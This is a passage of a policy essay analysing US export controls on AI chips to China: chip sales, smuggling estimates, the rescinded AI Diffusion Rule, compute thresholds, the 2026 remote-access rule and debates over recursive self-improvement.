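Timing is a harder issue for Allen. He dates the turning point to April 2018, when the United States took action against ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. In speeches from that period, Xi Jinping used the ZTE case to justify self-reliance. In 2019, when no significant American controls applied to it, the large Chinese chipmaker Yangtze Memory started a campaign to remove American technology from its production. More than 800 people from the company and its suppliers worked on the campaign full time.

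China's drive for self-sufficiency clearly began well before the AI chip controls of 2022. But the action against ZTE was itself a US export control, and Yangtze Memory acted because it feared more of them. Allen concedes this, calling it "strong evidence" that controls made Chinese leaders and companies want self-sufficiency more. He denies only that wanting it more is enough to achieve it faster.

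Allen has some evidence for that distinction. In September 2024, analysts at Bernstein Research compared China's chip industry with targets its government set in 2015. They found that China was likely to beat its goals for designing and manufacturing chips but might miss those for equipment and materials. Allen concludes that technical and market complexity predicts China's progress in each area better than the strength of American controls does. China also came to dominate solar cells, and the machines that make them, without any American controls on that equipment.

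Foreign companies can also speed up China's progress by selling and investing freely there. Tesla opened a factory in Shanghai and soon bought more than 95 percent of its parts locally. The suppliers it helped to develop now sell to its Chinese competitors.

This evidence doesn't show how fast Chinese chipmaking would have advanced without controls, as Allen more or less admits. The controls probably did add urgency, but lifting them wouldn't necessarily remove it, because Chinese leaders now know that Washington can cut them off again. Allen asks what would happen if the United States offered to sell China nuclear submarines. China would presumably buy them, take them apart to learn how they work and keep paying its own shipyards.

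### Do chip sales slow Chinese chipmaking?

Lewis's proposal was partly tried in 2025 and 2026. In April 2025 the Trump administration imposed a licence requirement that stopped sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2023 limits. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* recounts that, in a truce in June, China agreed to license rare earth exports and the United States agreed to allow licensed H20 sales. In July the administration told Nvidia that it would grant the licences.

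The argument for selling Nvidia chips to China was that Chinese companies would buy fewer from Huawei and have less reason to help it improve. But at the end of July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from ordering it. Nvidia reported H20 sales of only about $50 million for the quarter that ended in October, a tiny amount for a company of its size.

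In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip, and BIS issued the formal rule in January 2026. That month Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents the H200 could not enter the country. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new policy by November. That equals about 6 percent of Nvidia's unsold stock in late 2025.

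Sales this small can't have slowed Huawei much, and they don't show what large sales would have done. They do undermine one of Lewis's assumptions. He wrote that Chinese manufacturers would still prefer to buy American chips. Many AI companies probably would, but their government can overrule them. If Beijing limits imports to protect Huawei's market, offering to sell American chips won't take that market away.

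A second problem with the argument is that as long as Huawei can't meet demand, an extra Nvidia chip in China mostly adds to the country's computing power instead of replacing a Huawei chip. Nvidia sales might slow Huawei later, once it can make enough chips for buyers to have a real choice.

A contributor to CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a pair of opposing essays on export controls, gives a different reason to sell. The contributor calls the controls "clearly a self-inflicted wound" because they make China less dependent on the United States and so reduce Washington's leverage. This is partly right, but the leverage is the ability to cut off supply, so Washington could benefit from it only by using export controls or credibly threatening to.

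Opinion in Washington had moved against the sales by late 2026. Emily Harding of CSIS said on Bloomberg on 25 November that some policymakers felt misled by the claim that selling chips would hold back China's industry, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026). She said Chinese companies had obtained some of the best technology and were copying it. Her remarks are better evidence of policymakers' mood than of what Chinese factories are doing. She also thought careful policy could protect American technology while trade with China continued, but added that trade policy was not her area of expertise.

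Congress had started to act on this mood earlier in the year. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the AI Overwatch Act. According to Tech Policy Press, the bill would give each chamber 30 days to review, and possibly block, a licence for advanced chips. It would also forbid sales of any chip more powerful than the H200. McGuire expects Congress to pass a measure by the end of 2026 that keeps Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from China for at least 18 months. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) says Washington is more likely to settle somewhere between making deals with China and strictly enforcing the controls.

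### Can the United States hold smuggling down?

In 2025, Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell had only scattered cases as evidence. Singapore had charged three men over $390 million of servers containing banned Nvidia chips, and the *New York Times* had found vendors in Shenzhen who reported selling hundreds or thousands of restricted chips. The researchers correctly inferred from these cases, which were discovered largely by luck, that the trade was much bigger.

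Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That averages about 225,000 a year, similar to the lower estimates of Huawei's total AI chip output in 2025. Nvidia's chips are also typically more powerful than Huawei's.

Trade records also suggest smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade figures often differ for ordinary reasons, but this gap is very large.

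*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives the highest figure, using SemiAnalysis data that show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including cooling and networking, that would be about a million H100s. This figure may cover a longer period than the estimate of 450,000, but the gap is too large to put much trust in any exact number.

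Nvidia had long denied that its most advanced chips were being smuggled into China. On 3 December 2026 its CEO, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had publicly acknowledged the smuggling. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that House members had already questioned him in private for more than 11 hours that week.

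Much of the hearing was about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips and rented them to Chinese firms, and about Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. According to Grunewald, Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and found about 86,000 of them, but later said that further visits had identified "substantially" all the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

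Huang testified that he learned of a US investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and that Nvidia put the company on a no-sell list in June 2025. He maintained that Nvidia follows the rules but can't control where its chips go after it sells them. He did not tell the senators how many of the chips had reached China, which McGuire considers the most important fact the hearings should have established.

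Smuggling is also only one way Chinese developers get access to American chips despite the controls. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complaining in his opening statement that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. This was generally legal until a US rule restricted it in November 2026. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Moonshot, whose Kimi models lead the open-weight field, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, according to financing documents that the company disputes.

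These figures are evidence against the view that the controls were working as written, but they don't show that controls must fail. In one respect they support Allen's case. If almost half of China's AI computing power depends on smuggling and foreign rentals, the United States could still reduce that power a great deal by stopping even some of the smuggling and rentals.

Large-scale smuggling is also easier to spot than the size of a chip suggests. One chip fits in a pocket, but an AI lab needs thousands, in servers that draw a lot of power. Grunewald describes a Bangkok firm that reportedly received at least $2.5 billion of servers. Those servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity in a country that has only a few hundred, so someone should have questioned the order. BIS is a small office, and nobody has yet tried enforcing the chip controls with enough staff.

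In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to carry security features before export, possibly including periodic checks of their location. In CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Wessner and Shruti Sharma ask whether features built into chips can substitute for enforcement by institutions, and whether foreign buyers would still trust American technology. Their doubt on the first point seems justified. With location checks, BIS might have learned sooner which of Megaspeed's chips had moved, but investigators would still have had to find them and prosecutors would still have had to bring a case.

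## The AI Diffusion Rule: its design, the warnings from CSIS and what followed its rescission

Barath Harithas reads the AI Diffusion Rule as an admission that BIS could not follow every chip abroad. BIS would instead limit how many chips reached countries where smugglers worked, so that they had fewer to pass on to China. In February 2025, about three months before the Trump administration dropped the rule, Harithas called it a "technocratic tour de force" and warned that it could push much of the world away from American technology.

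### Three tiers

The top tier had 18 members, mostly old allies such as Australia, Britain, Germany and Japan, along with Taiwan and South Korea, which make most of the world's advanced chips. Buyers there could import as many AI chips as they liked. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms embargoes were in the bottom tier, where BIS would presume denial of any licence application.

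All other countries were in the middle tier, including Switzerland, India, Israel and Yemen, as well as Poland and the Baltic states, which belong to NATO. Harithas suggests that Washington doubted whether some friendly governments could enforce US re-export rules strictly enough.

Each middle-tier country could import up to the equivalent of 49,901 H100s through 2027. This was a total for the whole period, so a country that used it up in 2025 would have had to wait until 2028 for more. A buyer of up to 1,699 H100-equivalents only had to notify BIS, and those chips did not count towards the country's total.

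Companies could exceed these limits if BIS approved them. A company from a top-tier country that met 19 requirements, such as vetting staff, keeping records and disposing of old chips properly, could build data centers in most of the world. American companies with this approval had to keep at least 50 percent of their AI compute in the United States and at least 75 percent in top-tier countries, including the United States. They could put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country, so a company that wanted a full quarter of its compute in the middle tier would have had to spread it over at least four countries.

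A company from the middle tier could apply for a different approval, with a limit that rose from roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 270,000 at the end of 2026 and 320,000 at the end of 2027. Four federal departments had to agree, and the company had to show that it was cutting its ties to Chinese suppliers.

According to SemiAnalysis data cited by Harithas, the United States already had more than half of the world's AI data center capacity, and the top tier as a whole had more than three quarters. The percentages would therefore have changed little for most American companies. Malaysia had the most to lose. Its data center capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, and Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion there, which would probably have exceeded the 7 percent limit. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, also expected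 to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia, which helps explain why Washington was worried.

### A cap that shrank

BIS set the caps in "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed that also accounts for the precision of its arithmetic. As chips improved, each one would use up more of a country's allowance. Harithas converted the limits into newer Nvidia chips:

| Chip | Country cap | Small order without a licence | Approved middle-tier company, end of 2027 |
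|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 50,000 | 1,700 | 319,874 |
| B200 | 21,987 | 742 | 140,666 |
| GB300 | 13,192 | 448 | 84,400 |
| Typical 2027 chip (estimate) | 6,373 | 216 | 40,772 |

A B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s and a GB300 as about 3.8. The last row assumes that hardware performance doubles every 1.9 years. The amount of computing is the same throughout each column, so the cap shrinks only relative to what everyone else has. The compute of leading models is growing 4.6-fold a year, so a fixed stock of chips becomes about 21 times smaller relative to the frontier in two years.

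In another way, the cap was generous. According to Harithas, the stated aim was to keep middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule set at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the compute of GPT-4's generation. The H100's 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second is a peak for low-precision arithmetic. In large training runs the chip typically performs about 4 × 10¹⁴, around 40 percent of its peak at the 16-bit precision common in training. At that rate, 50,000 H100s perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months, so a country that put its whole allowance into one data center could have reached the threshold. Harithas thought middle-tier countries would probably lack the capacity. He may have been right in practice, since most would have divided their chips among many users, but the cap alone didn't guarantee it.

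### American clouds or a "Third Way"

Harithas explains how the rule could have tied middle-tier countries to American cloud companies. For example, a Malaysian firm might borrow heavily to build a data center with the power and cooling for Nvidia's newest chips. Its loan payments would come due while it waited for approval to buy the chips. A big American cloud company that already had approval could fill the racks at once, so the Malaysian firm would lease it the building. Local customers would then move their data to the American service, write their software for Nvidia's chips and train their staff to use both. After a few years, switching to Huawei would be very expensive.

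Harithas doubted that governments would put up with this for long. India and the Gulf states had staked a lot on AI, and the rule publicly required them to stay a generation behind. "No one tells a kid in the United States that they cannot be president," he wrote. He expected them to comply at first, buy every chip they could and then look for a "Third Way" that would leave them dependent on neither Washington nor Beijing. They could design specialised chips for particular industries, perhaps using RISC-V, an open standard on which anyone can base a processor. These would be worse than Nvidia's chips but might be good enough.

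Open models made the rule's limits easier to get around. A developer in Jakarta doesn't need 50,000 chips to adapt a model that DeepSeek has already trained and published. Harithas worried that restricting access to American compute would make China the main supplier of models to the countries in the rule's second tier.

In his view, the system would last only while complying cost less than switching, alternatives to American chips and software remained too inefficient even for mid-level uses, and China's own AI industry developed more slowly than Washington expected.

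Because the rule never took effect, later events are only an indirect test of this argument. China's chip production lagged. Harithas cites a projection of 1.8 million Huawei Ascend chips by the end of 2025, but later estimates put that year's output at 200,000 to 400,000. If China has had this much trouble replacing Nvidia, a group of middle-tier countries would probably have had more, so the hardware part of the Third Way looks doubtful. The worry about open models was better founded, but Chinese labs took the lead in them even without the rule.

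Harithas wanted Washington to keep the rule. He proposed a yearly review of its caps, American support for open models, and a "Tier 2A" with higher caps for countries that had invested heavily in data centers and would help with enforcement.

The Center for a New American Security's *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (April 2025) was more favourable. It endorsed the core security aims but accepted that the rule's complexity had alarmed American partners. It recommended keeping something like the caps for countries that could overtake the United States, naming the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and making small purchases easy for everyone else. This seems to fit the problem better than one cap for about 150 countries, most of which had no prospect of reaching it.

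### Can a compute threshold limit dangerous AI?

A government might control compute to keep a rival from getting the technology it has itself, or to stop anyone, including its own companies, from building a dangerous model. The CSIS papers are almost entirely about keeping compute from China. Harithas mentions the spread of dangerous AI mainly as a concern that might persuade Washington to accept alienating other countries, if it believed that human-level AI was only two or three years away.

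According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, BIS said the rule had the broader purpose of keeping advanced AI from "malicious actors" and giving access to those who accepted safety and security conditions. But the conditions Harithas describes mostly addressed theft and diversion. Exporting the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would have required a licence, with an exception for approved companies sending them to top-tier countries. Those companies also had to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights, and to let users reach a model only through narrow interfaces, so that an intruder could not copy it quickly.

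Approved companies also had to notify the authorities when they trained an advanced model. Harithas says the main fear was that a subsidiary would train a model abroad and send the weights to China, though a regulator concerned about dangerous capabilities would also want such a notice. None of these requirements limited the size of the models that American labs could train at home.

The rule did not cover models with published weights, so a developer could avoid the licence by releasing its model to everyone, including the people the rule was supposed to keep it from. The exemption is consistent with US export rules, which generally don't cover published information, but it is still a loophole. Harithas points out that developers in the middle tier could have trouble using it, because they would probably have to rent the compute for such a large model. A cloud company might refuse, since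 it couldn't know before training whether the developer would keep its promise to publish the weights.

Any fixed threshold also has trouble with better algorithms. If they improve 3-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated, then after three years the same capability needs only 1/27 of the compute:

10²⁶ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is close to what DeepSeek used for V3's final training run, assuming its chips also averaged about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. By early 2028, a buyer with one order of 1,699 H100-equivalents, small enough to need no licence, could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model from early 2025 after about two months of training. The 3-fold rate is an average and may not apply to every ability, but even half that progress would make a threshold set in 2025 badly out of date by 2028.

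CNAS acknowledged the gains in efficiency but still called compute America's "most defensible advantage". The best argument for this builds on Allen's point that labs with more chips can use the better algorithms too, so they should reach each new capability first. At Epoch's combined growth rate of 13.8-fold a year, a lab with a tenth of another's compute would reach any given level about ten and a half months later, if both used the same methods and their compute grew at the same rate.

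Compute controls can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability but not prevent it. A ten-month delay helps if someone uses it to prepare defences. To keep a capability from spreading for longer, BIS would have had to lower the threshold every year, and each cut would have brought many more developers under the rule.

### The rescission and Harithas's forecast

Harithas expected the Trump administration to keep the rule and extend it, because he thought it suited an "America First" policy and gave Washington something to bargain with. Less than three months later, on 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Companies would have had to start complying two days later. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) criticised the rule's burdensome requirements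 and the diplomatic harm from downgrading dozens of countries "to second-tier status". Harithas had warned of much the same diplomatic harm. BIS promised a replacement but gave no date.

BIS published three pieces of guidance the same day it announced the rule's rescission. The first warned companies about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascends. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) notes that this warning relied on General Prohibition 10, the ban on dealing in goods involved in an export violation. The second concerned the use of American chips to train or run Chinese AI models, and the third explained how to spot attempts to divert chips. The administration was still trying to hold back Huawei and catch smugglers, but it had dropped the rule's limits on everyone else.

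### Chinese subsidiaries abroad

CNAS had warned that "even short pauses in controls" could lead to stockpiling and smuggling. The rescission caused a problem of this kind because of how the rule had been drafted. Since November 2023, companies had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any firm headquartered in China, even if the firm's office or data center was in another country. In January 2025 BIS moved this requirement into the part of the regulations that contained the new worldwide licence. Four months later BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which left unclear whether it would still enforce the older requirement.

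BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on Sunday 31 May, said that the decision to stop enforcing the new parts of the AI Diffusion Rule had never affected the license requirement, because the requirement was older than the rule. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* instead reported the same events as the end of a year in which the administration had "left the door open". Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) took a position between the two, saying that the guidance ended an ambiguity.

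BIS has a reasonable legal argument, but the agency caused the confusion. In May 2025 it told officials not to enforce the rule and made no exception for the 2023 requirement. The new guidance also did not require data centers to stop using chips they already had. The number of chips Chinese subsidiaries bought in that year is unknown.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The guidance covered chips that Chinese companies bought abroad, but those companies could still rent chips owned by others. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate access to chips over the internet. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that many people saw a gap in BIS's existing powers over cloud computing.

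The administration acted on 16 November without waiting for the Senate, and BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect three days later. Its central provision applies to the chip rather than the internet connection. A seller needs a licence if it knows a chip will go to a data center that supplies "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries.

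Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, added up across data centers that work as one. An H100 is rated at about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, or 200 GB300s. A cluster of that size would need about five months to repeat DeepSeek V3's final training run. The limit is low enough to matter for training, but Chinese customers can still rent chips for smaller jobs.

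Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold got 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS can't easily take back chips already in Malaysia, but an operator that wants the next generation of chips has a good reason to comply.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see in online shops and on social media. This exemption could be hard to enforce. ByteDance, for example, needs a great deal of compute to recommend videos and also develops its own AI models, so an inspector at its data center would have to find out which task the chips were being used for.

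BIS also required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the sales are reported. Harithas had named all of these countries except Thailand as places the old rule would hurt, and the exemption gives American cloud companies the kind of advantage there that he had described. In August, the Tom's Hardware article *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had called the planned measure a "cut-down AI diffusion rule".

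This makes only part of his forecast correct. The new rule has no worldwide tiers or national caps, and it formally repealed most of the old one, including the control on model weights. CNAS had recommended keeping the protections for weights or, failing that, requiring cloud providers to check who was using large amounts of compute. Data centers must now run similar checks, though mainly to find Chinese customers.

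BIS (2026) stated in its own press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. In Stan's (2026) *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, a Council on Foreign Relations fellow said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." According to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026), the administration had resisted further controls of this kind until the scandal over Nvidia and Megaspeed.

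Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the delay was a political choice, and more inspectors at BIS would not have been enough to prevent it.

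CSIS experts discussed the consequences for industry and for competition with China in Kurland's *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (2026), published the day before the rule took effect.

### Recursive self-improvement

By late 2026 the argument over chips had become partly about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Labs already do some of this, but models cannot yet develop their successors fully without human help. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls believe the United States has a short time to use its lead in compute before that happens. Jensen Huang and others regard recursive self-improvement as one more step in the normal development of AI, and expect tighter controls to speed up China's efforts to do without American chips.

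Rhodium estimated that if Washington strictly enforced controls on smuggling and remote access and withdrew the H200 licences, the United States would have 12 times as much compute as Chinese companies in 2027, instead of 6 times. By 2030 the ratio would be 17 if China's chip production grew slowly and 5 if it grew fast. If Washington instead made a deal that let Chinese firms rent chips through American cloud companies, the ratio would peak at 7 in 2027 and fall to 5 or 3 by 2030, again depending on China's chip production. By the end of the decade, the ratio therefore depends about as much on China's chip production as on American policy.

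At Epoch's growth rates, doubling the gap in 2027 would add only about three months to the American lead. This assumes that both countries use the same algorithms, so Chinese labs would have to keep up with American methods, as DeepSeek did. But if AI systems do most of the research, the systems running on a lab's chips will also develop its algorithms, and the lab with the most chips could pull ahead of labs that are only good at copying. The extra three months might then matter a great deal. Much of the case for the strictest controls depends on whether progress will work like that, which nobody knows yet.

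According to Rhodium, those who want to limit the speed of frontier AI development because the models could be dangerous also want strict chip controls. They think the United States can risk slowing down only if China slows down too. But the November rule restricts only China's side of the race, and American labs can use the extra time to go faster.
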